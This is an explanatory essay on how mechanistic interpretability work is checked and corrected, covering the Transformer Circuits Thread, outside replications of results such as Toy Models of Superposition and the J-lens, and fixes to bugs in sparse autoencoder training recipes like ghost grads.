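How much selection matters also depends on the claim. One well-tested family of neurons is enough to show that a network contains some curve detectors, and the Distill team's tests of curve neurons met that standard. *Zoom In* also made the much broader claim that features are the basic units of neural networks. Supporting that claim requires evidence about ordinary neurons too.

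Readers can't tell whether the visualisations are informative just by seeing all of them. Researchers have tested how informative they are in experiments with people. A clear picture may still give the wrong idea of what a neuron does on real photographs.

### Do readers learn more?

Conlen's chapter with Fred Hohman and others is the broadest survey of the evidence on whether interactivity helps readers. They matched the techniques used in sixty interactive articles with research from education, psychology and journalism. Some techniques have good support. For example, readers remember data better if they first guess the trend, as in the New York Times charts that ask people to finish drawing a line. Quizzes help people remember what they have read, and learners do better when a complicated lesson comes in short segments.

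The evidence for animation is more mixed. Conlen notes that many studies that found a benefit may have given the animation group different information from the group with static pictures. Later work found that animation helps people follow a change from one chart to another. Layout may matter too. In one experiment, readers understood slideshows better than scrolling pages. Another found no significant difference in engagement between the two.

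Hohman told Storybench that the benefit was a "moderate boost in information retention". That seems a reasonable summary for teaching in general, but most of these studies tested one technique at a time, often on students or readers of journalism, so they are only indirect evidence about research articles. They also measured how well people learned what an author wanted to teach, and a reader can remember a claim without noticing that it is wrong.

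In a separate study, Conlen collected records of more than 50,000 visits to three interactive articles. On desktop computers, about 85% of visitors to an article on musical rhythm played its interactive beats, and 73% reached the end. The median visit lasted 86 seconds. The median visit to an article on dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes UMAP, lasted 116 seconds. About 76% of desktop readers reached the end, and 59% of those readers clicked to see an additional algorithm.

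These figures are much higher than Distill's 3%, probably because clicking a button or hovering over a picture is far easier than opening a code notebook. The New York Times, by contrast, has reported that only a fraction of its readers use the interactive parts of its stories, though the articles and audiences are too different for a direct comparison. Conlen also thought that many readers who scrolled quickly to the end, using a few components on the way, had engaged only superficially. Two minutes is probably too little time to check a scientific claim with an interactive diagram.

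Low use of interactive features is less of a problem for checking an article than for teaching a class, where the teacher wants most students to benefit. One competent reader is enough to find a mistake and report it publicly.

### The cost of making and keeping them

Interactive articles take a lot of work to make. Greydanus advised allowing twice as long as for a conference paper, and Conlen compares the work to building a website. Authors often have to program each diagram from scratch. Conlen and Hohman started the Parametric Press, a magazine of interactive articles. For its first issue, which had five articles, they and their colleagues spent four months helping authors with whatever writing, design or programming skills the authors lacked.

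Better software can reduce the work. Conlen built a tool called Fidyll that turns a single source file into a web article, a slideshow, a video and a PDF. For three test articles, using it took 82–90% less code, not counting the text, than writing three web versions separately. He had not yet observed other people using it. AI coding tools have presumably made the programming easier since then, but authors still need to work out what a diagram should show. Some articles don't need one, and Greydanus points out that several strong Distill articles had no elaborate diagrams or demonstrations.

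Interactive pages also exclude some readers. Scrolling effects give some people motion sickness, and interactive graphics need extra work before blind readers can use them with a screen reader. In the three articles whose visits Conlen recorded, many features were switched off or static on phones.

Unusual formats can also be harder to index. The ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists the atlas article under its short title, *Activation Atlas* (Carter, 2019). Distill articles have no traditional abstract, so someone has to supply a summary for the index, a small task that must be repeated for each article.

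Keeping the articles working is harder because browsers and programming libraries change. Conlen warns that an interactive page may stop working after a few years. The text might remain readable when the diagram that supported it no longer runs. The Parametric Press tried to prevent this by offering a downloadable archive of each article, which readers can replay without the original website.

A page can also change because its authors edit it. Distill's public repositories let readers see every revision of Goh's article since publication, as well as its early drafts. Without such a record, a reader who returns to a web article may find that a figure they cited has changed and have no way to recover the original.

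## Who checks the articles on the Transformer Circuits Thread?

The Transformer Circuits Thread kept Distill's style of article but has no outside editor. Anthropic's team mentioned Distill's hiatus in the site's introduction but did not argue against peer review there. Chris Olah had helped write such an argument five months earlier in Distill's closing statement, so the team may not have felt much need for peer review.

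The introduction doesn't set out a review procedure, but the articles' acknowledgements, contribution statements and published comments show roughly how the checking works.

### From draft to published article

Anthropic staff are the first to check the articles. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the site's first full article, lists who did what. Chris Olah drafted it, Nelson Elhage edited it for clarity, Neel Nanda made the explanations easier to follow, and other staff tested the explanations.

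The authors also discuss their work with people elsewhere. They thanked Martin Wattenberg, Jeff Wu and three others for detailed feedback on the 2021 article. Wattenberg was an author of the team's next article on superposition, so the people who give feedback can also be collaborators.

Some articles end with a "Comments & Replications" section, which the team modelled on the original Circuits thread and Distill's discussion of adversarial examples. The authors invite outside researchers to write for it and can add replies and updates. In February 2023 Olah used it to summarise 14 months of follow-up work on the 2021 article. He called the team's lack of progress on MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, the article's biggest weakness. He also listed an alternative to the superposition theory.

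Comments can arrive long after an article comes out, when few people will notice them. The team acknowledged this in its January 2024 Circuits Update, explaining that some comments came from reviewers of early drafts and others arrived well after publication. The update included a "New Comment Digest" covering one article, *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 study that applied a sparse autoencoder to a very small language model.

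### Six replications of one article

The system worked well for Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to find out whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Each network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustments, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers generated the data, so they knew what the features were. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features if all five were usually active. If most were usually zero, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

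Six individuals or groups reported repeating parts of this work:

| Who | What they repeated | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | All the plots in two sections and one from a third | Successful replication; results depend heavily on the activation function (here, ReLU) |
| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | The experiments in two sections | Successful replication, plus a solution the authors had missed |
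| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | Plots from three parts of the article | Similar plots, "with very little fuss" |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Some of the key graphs | Plots consistent with the article |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Several results | Successful replication, then a way to train toy networks without polysemantic neurons |
| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | The basic results and a later section on neurons | Identical findings |

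Schiefer was an author of the original article, so his group was not fully independent.

McGrath solved the simplest case exactly, with two features and one dimension. In one solution, the features have weights of 1 and −1. When only one feature is active, h is positive for the first and negative for the second, and ReLU sets the inactive feature's output to zero. McGrath found another solution, with weights of about 0.7 each, for cases where both features are important and often active. Both outputs are then the average of the two features, so they don't distinguish one feature from the other. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could happen unless the features were correlated.

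According to the authors, the replicators wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than a rerun of the original code. The authors had found some of their results surprising, and wrote that the replications made them more confident that a bug hadn't caused those results.

None of the comments mentions repeating the experiments that linked superposition to adversarial examples, and *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024), a personal project that one reader began in autumn 2023, set out to redo every plot in the article. It appeared on its author's own site and isn't among the article's comments, so a reader of the article could easily miss it.

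In his comment on the article, Nanda tested its assumption that networks represent features as directions. Wattenberg and others had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could work out the state of the board from its activations with a small neural network, but not with a simpler linear method, which should have worked if the transformer represented each square's state as a direction. Olah predicted that the transformer might be representing a different set of features as directions.

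Nanda, who had independently reached the same idea, found that Olah was right. The transformer plays both sides, and it records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The linear method worked once Nanda described the squares that way. When he changed the activations along the directions he had found, the transformer made legal moves for the altered board. Olah had made his prediction when the evidence pointed the other way, so this was a real test of the theory, though only in one small network.

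### The direction Nanda couldn't explain

Nanda also replicated the main result of *Towards Monosemanticity*. He trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer language model, which anyone can download, and could interpret a significant fraction of the autoencoder's features. He released two trained autoencoders and a tutorial.

More than half of Nanda's features hardly ever fired. Anthropic had the same problem with its widest SAEs, where rare features with no obvious meaning took up most of the capacity. Each feature in an SAE has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Nanda's new finding was that the encoder vectors of the rare features nearly all pointed the same way, even though their decoder vectors looked random.

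The same direction appeared when Nanda trained SAEs from different random starting points. He took this as a sign that it reflected something real in the language model, but he couldn't work out what it meant. When he trained another SAE to avoid the direction, the rare features gathered along a new one.

In the Circuits Update of February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan offered an explanation. It depends on how an SAE calculates the strength f of a feature:

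f = ReLU(e · (x − b) + c)

Here x is the list of neuron activations, b is a fixed list that the SAE subtracts first, e is the encoder vector and c is the feature's bias, a single number. Some neurons are only weakly active on any text, so for them x − b barely changes. Suppose x − b is always about −0.2 for one such neuron, and its weight in e is 0.5. The neuron then lowers the total by about 0.1 on every input, as reducing c by that amount would.

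Training penalises active features, so whenever a feature without a useful decoder direction fires, training pushes it down. This lowers c, shrinks the feature's weights on most neurons towards zero, and strengthens its weights on the quiet neurons in whatever way lowers f. All the failing features therefore end up relying on the same quiet neurons, and their encoder vectors point the same way.

If this is correct, Nanda was half right. The direction depends on which of the language model's neurons are quiet, but the features gather there because of how the SAE trains. Templeton, Batson and Henighan called this a potential account and reported confirming some of its implications on larger models. They concluded that the rare features were mostly ones that the penalty had killed before they became useful.

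A reviewer could hardly have discovered the shared direction by reading the article, because finding it required training an SAE and inspecting its weights. Anthropic published the explanation less than five months after the article, but in a Circuits Update, so someone who reads Nanda's comment beside the article has to look elsewhere for it.

### A correction halfway down the page

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* contains a mistake that the team has acknowledged. The article is about attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. It introduced induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a passage and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head looks back to the token after the first "Harry" and copies it. It finds that token using a head in an earlier layer,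 which marks each token with the one before it.

One diagram showed how strongly each second-layer head depended on each first-layer head in a small transformer. To measure this, the team multiplied together tables of weights from the two heads and took the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their software changed the order of multiplication to save time. That is safe for some quantities but not for this one, as two small tables show:

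A = [0 1; 0 0]  B = [1 0; 0 0]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) AB contains only zeros, so its norm is 0. BA contains a single 1, so its norm is 1.

The faulty calculation happened to respond strongly to the link that an induction head needs and to filter out other kinds of link, so the transformer looked simpler than it was. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The main link is still there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues say the bug affected no other diagram. It was probably hard for them to spot because the faulty diagram fitted their theory. An outsider writing new code from the article's formulas would have had a better chance of finding the bug.

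Readers who reach the diagram should see the correction, because a notice directly above it points to a detailed comment and a corrected version near the end. But the top of the article has no notice, and the text under the diagram still includes the claim that the only significant link is with a single first-layer head. Olah explains the bug thoroughly in his comment but doesn't give the date of the correction or say who found the problem. Distill's public revision history would have shown at least the date. The team returned to the article in a July 2025 Circuits Update, which RSS Parrot lists as a separate entry.

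### Outside comments on the workspace article

The team still invites outside comments on at least some major articles. On 6 July 2026 it published one with a much bolder claim, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The title refers to a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which a person is conscious of something when it enters a shared "workspace" that many specialised brain processes can use.

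Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude, Anthropic's language model. They developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the tokens the model later produces, averaged over many texts. The lens identifies concepts that the model is ready to express, whether or not it does so. They call this set of representations the J-space.

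In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but it still continued the text in Spanish.

Anthropic asked three groups to comment and collected the responses of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a separate document on its website. Dehaene and Naccache also posted their part, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), on a site that Anthropic doesn't control. In it, they describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June, while the article they were commenting on was still changing, partly because of their questions. They put later findings in italics so readers can see which results came after their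 first draft.

Two of their objections were about how closely the J-space resembles a human workspace:

- In people, a faint stimulus either breaks through into awareness or fades away. Dehaene and Naccache saw no evidence of a similar threshold in Claude. A later analysis found that Claude's early layers represent an ambiguous input as ambiguous, but the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation.
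- The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. A later analysis found many overlapping concepts but only about six coherent ideas in total.

Journal reviewers ask for extra analyses in much the same way, but Dehaene and Naccache couldn't block publication if the answers were poor. They still thought the article had not fully demonstrated the threshold effect.

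Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems might be conscious, praised the research but found the case for a global workspace "not conclusive". The article's title nevertheless presents the workspace as a finding. A journal editor could have insisted on a more cautious title.

Anthropic also didn't need outside approval for its publicity. Its summary claimed that without its J-space, Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Dehaene and Naccache described the same kind of experiment more carefully, saying that it impaired tasks requiring flexible reasoning.

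### Who gets asked to comment

Elhage and colleagues invited comments on *Toy Models* from researchers they had already discussed preliminary results with. All the replications published in those comments succeeded. That is encouraging, but readers can't tell whether anyone else tried to replicate the results, failed, and didn't write a comment.

Some commenters also have close ties to the team. Nanda co-wrote the 2021 article, then commented as an outsider on *Toy Models*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and the workspace article. Jermyn was an independent researcher when he commented on *Toy Models*, and by January 2024 he was writing Circuits Updates for Anthropic. Dehaene and Naccache have an intellectual stake. They called the J-space a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a testable version of their own theory.

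These connections don't make the comments wrong. Few people can replicate an interpretability result in weeks, and many of those who can will know the authors. Nanda also criticised the work. He thought some of the experiments on whether Claude knows it is being tested might just have made Claude less likely to say certain words. But an editor would probably have looked for at least one reviewer with no connection to the authors and no stake in the theory.

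### Checking claims about closed models

The team's early articles are easier to check than its recent ones. Anyone with modest computing power can train the toy networks from 2022 or a one-layer language model like the one from 2023. The team later studied Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. Anthropic doesn't release the weights of these models, so outsiders can prompt them but can't record their activations or repeat an experiment that changes their internals.

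The usual way to check an article is to try its method on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft of the workspace article, and he tested the J-lens on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They built the lens from 25 short texts, while the original used 1,000. The work took few resources, and an AI coding agent did a fairly good job of implementing the method from the paper. They also built a rough version for a much larger Qwen model in about an hour on eight specialised chips.

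Nanda wrote that they had replicated the core claims, but the detailed results were mixed:

| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognising a concept across languages; recognising misspelt words | Replicated |
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Changing the middle step of a two-step factual question | Ambiguous |
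| Planning rhymes; multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The ambiguous result shows why such experiments are hard to interpret. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first compute "France" and then "Paris". If so, replacing "France" at the right layer should change the answer more than replacing "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Claude. In Qwen, replacing the answer itself always had the larger effect, so the experiment may only have made a related word more likely. Nanda suspected that his questions were too easy.

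Nanda's team did not clearly reproduce the results on two-step questions, rhymes and arithmetic, which matters because he had found those experiments especially convincing in the original article. He thought mistakes by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures, and either is plausible. But outsiders still depend on Anthropic's own experiments for the strongest evidence about Claude.

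A successful replication on another model supports the general claim that language models have something like a J-space, which is arguably the more important claim, but it can't confirm particular findings about Claude. For instance, when researchers gave Claude fabricated search results, its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fraud" even when its reply did not. People outside Anthropic can't check this finding by testing a different model, such as Qwen.

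Other outsiders have tried Anthropic's methods without joining its comment process. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the J-lens on an open model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method behind Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs to a computation that researchers already understood, which lets them check the result against the known mechanism. They couldn't do this with Claude even if they had full access to its weights, because nobody yet knows how most of its computations work.

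## How are preliminary results labelled, and what becomes of them?

The short notes in Circuits Updates come with a warning instead of the outside comments that accompany some full articles on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic's team leaves readers to decide how much to discount the notes' results.

The warning, which compares the notes to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, has appeared since the first issue, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The team says it is reporting developing ideas for people who work in the field. Some are from projects it expects to publish more about within months, and others are minor points that will probably never become a paper.

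The notice's wording was the same in January 2024 and June 2026. Only the August and September 2025 issues differ, beginning the notice with "In these monthly updates". RSS Parrot lists an issue for every month from July to November 2025, but publication was irregular overall, with two issues in 2023, eight in 2024, seven in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026, and two gaps of about six months.

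No Circuits Update came out for the last three months of 2024, but the team published three "preliminary notes" on separate pages in that time, including the one on crosscoders. A gap in the updates therefore doesn't necessarily mean the team had nothing preliminary to publish.

### Labels for a page and labels for a claim

The lab-meeting notice applies to every note on a page, though the notes can differ a lot. The January 2024 issue contains a training method the team was already using, some early results from models with billions of parameters, and a list of open problems that the team describes as off-the-cuff. Readers can't tell from the notice which of these the team is confident in, or which it is developing into papers.

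Other labels are more specific:

| Label | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lab-meeting notice | Top of Circuits Updates | Every note on the page |
| "Preliminary note" | Index entries for crosscoders and three other pages, 2024–2025 | One page |
| "Informal note" | Index entries for two essays, 2022 and 2023 | One page |
| "Biologist's field notes" | January 2024 Circuits Update | The descriptions in one table |
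| "Extremely preliminary results" | May 2023 Circuits Update | One experiment |
| Epistemic status | Top of some forum posts | Usually one post, sometimes separate claims within it |

Readers can learn from a narrower warning, such as the "field notes" label, how researchers chose their examples and how carefully they checked them. In January 2024, Jermyn, Conerly and colleagues listed features that an SAE had found in an eight-layer language model, such as one for causes of death and another for email spam. They were moderately confident in their descriptions, but less so than in those of the features they had inspected closely for *Towards Monosemanticity*. They also said they had been looking for features relevant to safety, so the table was "very much not a random sample".

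In May 2023, Olah and Batson used an equally precise label for a toy experiment with features arranged around a circle. They added that one result might be a failure of training rather than a real effect.

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the usual label is an epistemic status, an opening statement of how confident the author is and how much work went into the post. An author might write that the post took a weekend and that they are about 60% sure of the main claim. Authors write a new one for each post, so it can be more informative than a fixed notice. But it is voluntary, and many authors use looser wording. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, introduced a set of short results in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* as work that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper".

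### Ghost grads

The best-documented case of a preliminary result going out of date is "ghost grads", a trick for reviving dead features. Dead features are SAE features that never activate, so they use computing power without contributing anything.

Dead features are hard to revive because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the error. If a feature's input to ReLU is always negative, its output is always zero, and a small change in its weights doesn't affect the error, so training doesn't adjust them.

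Anthropic's earlier remedy was resampling, which gives dead features fresh weights at intervals during training. On 23 January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton announced that ghost grads worked "significantly better". At each step of training, the method does the following:

1. It runs the SAE as usual and records the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
2. It runs the dead features alone, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. A feature counts as dead if it hasn't fired for 2 million tokens.
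3. It rescales their combined output to half the length of the residual.
4. It measures the squared distance between this output and the residual.
5. It rescales that distance to match the ordinary reconstruction error, then adds it to the total that training tries to reduce.

The exponential function solves the problem with ReLU. For an input of −3, ReLU gives 0 and has a slope of 0. The exponential's output and slope are both about 0.05, so the feature gets a small update. Since the combined output is deliberately too short, these updates tend to raise the features' inputs until some fire again. They also turn the features towards whatever the SAE was failing to capture.

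Jermyn and Templeton reported that SAEs trained this way had few dead features and often none. With the same number of live features, these SAEs performed at least as well as those trained with resampling. The method roughly doubled the computation required, but Jermyn and Templeton thought this was often worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large SAE could be dead even after resampling.

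A month later, Tom Conerly reported a bug. For the first part of training, Anthropic's code had marked every feature as dead, so the extra push applied to all of them. When the team removed the bug, the loss, which combines the reconstruction error and the penalty for active features, got slightly worse. A reader who had followed the January instructions correctly would therefore have built something different from what Anthropic had tested, and possibly less effective.

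Conerly also reported a limitation that the January note had not mentioned. Ghost grads were a big improvement for one-layer language models, but made little difference in early experiments on larger models. He wrote that the team didn't have a great understanding of when or why the method helped.

By 21 March the team had fixed other bugs and changed other parts of the training process. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues announced that, with those changes, they no longer saw meaningful gains from several methods they had recommended. These included ghost grads and two of February's suggestions (changing an optimiser setting called Beta1, and pruning). They maintained that the methods had been real improvements to the process they were using at the time.

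On 26 April, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues published a new training recipe that used neither ghost grads nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. They thought the most important change was to the penalty on active features. The old recipe fixed the length of each feature's direction d at 1 and penalised the feature's strength f. The new one let the length vary and penalised f multiplied by the length of d. If it had penalised f alone, an SAE could have halved f and doubled d, which would have halved the penalty and left the reconstruction unchanged.

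The new recipe had caveats too. The researchers hadn't tested each decision separately, and they had focused on lowering the loss without checking whether a lower loss gave better features.

The episode took about three months, roughly as long as a conference takes to decide on a paper. If Jermyn and Templeton had submitted ghost grads to a conference in January, they would probably still have been waiting for the decision when their team stopped using the method.

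### Links from the old pages

Anthropic's team kept the January note as written and added a line directly under its title to say that their views on ghost grads had changed and to point readers to the March update. They added the same line to Conerly's February note, and a similar one about Beta1 and pruning to the February list of improvements.

These links are much easier to find than the correction halfway down *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, because readers see them before the claim they qualify. But they are undated and all point to March, so a reader of the January note doesn't learn directly about the February bug or the April recipe. The original text below the added line still recommends the method.

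### A quick adoption, and another bug

At least one outside researcher, Joseph Bloom, was using ghost grads within ten days. He released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, an older language model that interpretability researchers often study, in a LessWrong post of 2 February, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). Bloom was in a research training programme, mentored by Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy.

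Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 features on a billion tokens. He could now train one with 25,000 features on 300 million tokens in three hours, with similar results. He credited three changes, including ghost grads.

By the next day, someone had found a mistake in Bloom's code, which applied ReLU before the exponential instead of after it. For a dead feature, ReLU turns the negative input into 0, and the exponential of 0 is always 1, so the slope is again zero and the feature gets no gradient to make it activate. Bloom ran more tests and concluded that the later layers had few dead features because he had reduced the number of features, and that this had hidden the bug. When he implemented ghost grads correctly, they did leave fewer features dead.

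Bloom corrected the post quickly and openly, adding two updates at the top and editing one of the affected passages. But he missed a sentence further down, which still claims that the share of dead features is far lower than anyone could get without ghost gradients. Someone who searches the page for the method's effect could easily find this incorrect claim.

Bloom had been wrong about why his training worked, but the SAEs themselves were fine. A standard test is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. GPT-2's loss is normally about 3.3, and with Bloom's SAEs it was between about 3.3 and 3.6. Other people could measure the trained SAEs directly, whether or not his explanation was right, and Neuronpedia still hosts them in 2026.

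In its June 2024 Circuits Update, Anthropic reported that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had used a variant of ghost grads in which the most active of the dead features learn to model the reconstruction error. This was one of their two main tools for preventing dead features. The other was to start the SAE's encoder as a transposed copy of its decoder, which Anthropic's April recipe also did. The January claim had therefore been too general, since ghost grads were useful in OpenAI's training process even though they were redundant in Anthropic's.

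### A negative result that didn't last

The February 2024 issue also reported a failed experiment on shrinkage, a problem in SAEs. The usual sparsity penalty grows in proportion to a feature's strength, so it weakens every active feature, including those that should be strong. As a result, the reconstruction is too weak.

Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues tried a different penalty for a feature of strength x:

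penalty = (A/B) × tanh(Bx)

The researchers choose the constants A and B, and the tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off. If B is 1, the slope is about A for a weak feature, so the penalty works much like the old one. When x reaches 3, the slope has fallen to about 1% of A, and the penalty barely affects the feature.

For a given number of active features, the new SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, and some fired on more than 10% of inputs. The researchers varied both constants and made small changes to the SAE's design, but this didn't solve the problem. They put the idea aside "for now" and said they had no solid explanation for the frequent features.

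This result was poorly suited to a conference paper because it came with no working method or theory. Publishing it as a note could save other groups some time. It could also discourage them from trying something that would have worked under different conditions, and later evidence suggests that this risk was real.

In June 2024, Anthropic tested two newer kinds of SAE that also reduce shrinkage. Researchers scored 100 features for consistency and complexity without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between the new SAEs and ordinary ones. The new SAEs also had more features that fired frequently. In one that allowed 100 active features at a time, dozens fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. In a much sparser one that allowed 20, the frequent features didn't seem to be a problem. Anthropic concluded that the tanh penalty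 "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large and very sparse SAEs. The team inferred this from similar methods and hadn't retrained any SAEs with tanh.

In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues published another training recipe that used a tanh function as its sparsity penalty. They didn't discuss the February 2024 result or explain why the old problem no longer ruled the method out, though the reason may be that the rest of the recipe was quite different by then. The recipe also included a new term for preventing dead features, which they had found extremely helpful, so dead features were still a problem.

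Unlike the ghost grads note, the February note on tanh has no link to the later work. Anyone who reads it today will learn that the approach "no longer seems promising", although Anthropic later recommended a version of it.

### A missing square root

The January 2025 recipe also has a correction. Each decoder weight starts training at a random value between two limits. The first version of the page gave these limits as −1/n and 1/n, where n is the number of values in the input, but the correct limits are −1/√n and 1/√n.

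If n is 4,096, 1/n is about 0.00024 and 1/√n is about 0.016, so the weights in the first version would start out 64 times too small. The authors offered the recipe as a starting point for groups outside Anthropic, some of which might have copied the incorrect formula.

The correction is at the top of the note and gives both the wrong formula and the right one, so anyone can check their own code against it. Because it doesn't date the change, readers can't use an outside project's start date to tell whether the project used the wrong formula.

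### The case for early, qualitative work

Two weeks after the tanh note, Olah and Jermyn used it as a cautionary example in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), an essay that defends much of the team's approach to preliminary work. They argued that young sciences depend on qualitative observations and become quantitative later. For example, biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells in cancer research.

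They were particularly critical of papers that define a measure, claim it tracks some interesting property, and then report it very precisely. The graphs look rigorous, but the claim that the measure tracks the property is usually the weak point. They thought the tanh experiment showed this danger, because the summary statistics looked promising until people examined the features.

"Reflections on Qualitative Research" proposes trusting qualitative results that show a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or to have come from the measuring instrument. One example is the cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope, which were too detailed for the lens to have produced. Another is the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. The paper argues that evidence this striking holds up even if a researcher has cherry-picked it, since Hooke's cells would be real however many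 uninteresting things he had looked at first.

Olah and Jermyn admitted that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. They gave the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network. These maps can look beautifully structured, but much of that structure comes from the original image, so it may reveal little about the network.

Their argument works well for claims that something exists, but it gives little support to a claim that one method is better than another, which depends on fair comparisons across a range of models. Ghost grads was a claim of that kind, so it needed wider testing more than closer inspection. Even the tanh example was less clear than Olah and Jermyn thought. Looking at the features did reveal a problem that didn't show up in the numbers, but the team seems to have drawn too broad a conclusion from it.

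In the April 2024 issue, Tom Henighan made a different argument for tolerating mistakes. Scientists once thought heat was a substance, called caloric, that flowed from hot objects to cold ones. The theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it to develop the principle behind heat engines. Henighan thought superposition might also prove wrong and still lead to useful work. This is a fair reason to publish uncertain theories, but it is less relevant to training recipes, which people copy because they expect them to work.

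### Notes that became papers

Some notes develop as promised in the notice. In May 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were building the infrastructure to look for features systematically with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. Earlier experiments had given them features that seemed to make sense, but they had no persuasive evidence that these features were the "fundamental truth" about a network rather than just a convenient view of it. In the same issue, Henighan and Olah worried that standard dictionary learning might solve a subtly different problem from the one they cared about. SAEs seemed safer in that respect but were more fragile.

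*Towards Monosemanticity* came out less than five months later, but it didn't settle the original doubt. In January 2024, Jermyn and colleagues described earlier work on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They had expected these networks to be easier than language models but found them harder. Dictionary learning produced several features for each digit, corresponding to different ways of drawing it, but there was no clear sign that these were the network's "true features". They wrote that this pattern had continued in their newer work.

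The January 2024 issue also contained early versions of two later projects:

- Templeton and colleagues reported finding features in models with billions of parameters. Many of these features responded to the same concept in different languages, such as one for uniqueness. Four months later, the team published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, about features in Claude 3 Sonnet.
- Templeton, Batson and colleagues described a relative of the SAE that predicts the activations at a later point in the network, where an ordinary SAE reconstructs the ones it was given. They couldn't say whether its features were better, but expected it to make circuits much easier to analyse. Researchers now call this a transcoder, and a version of it is central to *Circuit Tracing*, which the team published in March 2025. That August, the team published an article on how transcoders can go wrong.

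These three examples suggest that readers of the early issues got several months' notice of what the team would publish next. Because all three are successes, they don't show how often a note leads to anything.

Notes can also follow up on a paper. In March 2025 the team reported that Claude uses some of the same features for a sentence and its translation. Jermyn and Gurnee returned to this result in September and noticed that the overlap was greater for longer texts. This could be an artefact, such as features firing weakly for no good reason, or the model could be building up a fuller understanding as it reads.

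They compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. The translations overlapped more in the last sentence than in the first, while unrelated sentences overlapped less. Both results fit the second explanation. They admitted favouring it from the start because it matched their intuitions, and said they had investigated to be sure. The check was useful but would have been too slight for a conference paper.

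### A note with a paper behind it

By 2026 the lab-meeting notice no longer accurately described every note. Der, Kamath and Thompson introduced turn-averaged SAEs in the June issue and referred readers to a full paper for the details.

An ordinary SAE lists the active features for every token, which can be far too many to read. A 300-token reply with 50 active features per token has 15,000 feature activations. The new method averages the model's activations over the whole reply and trains an SAE on the averages, so the same reply would have about 50 active features.

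The test used Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model. In one example, the model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is more useful to someone looking for errors.

They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the two methods on a set of turns:

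| Test | Turn-averaged SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Which set of features describes the turn more completely? | Preferred 77% of the time | – |
| Can the judge use the features to pick the turn out of ten? | 74% | 95% |

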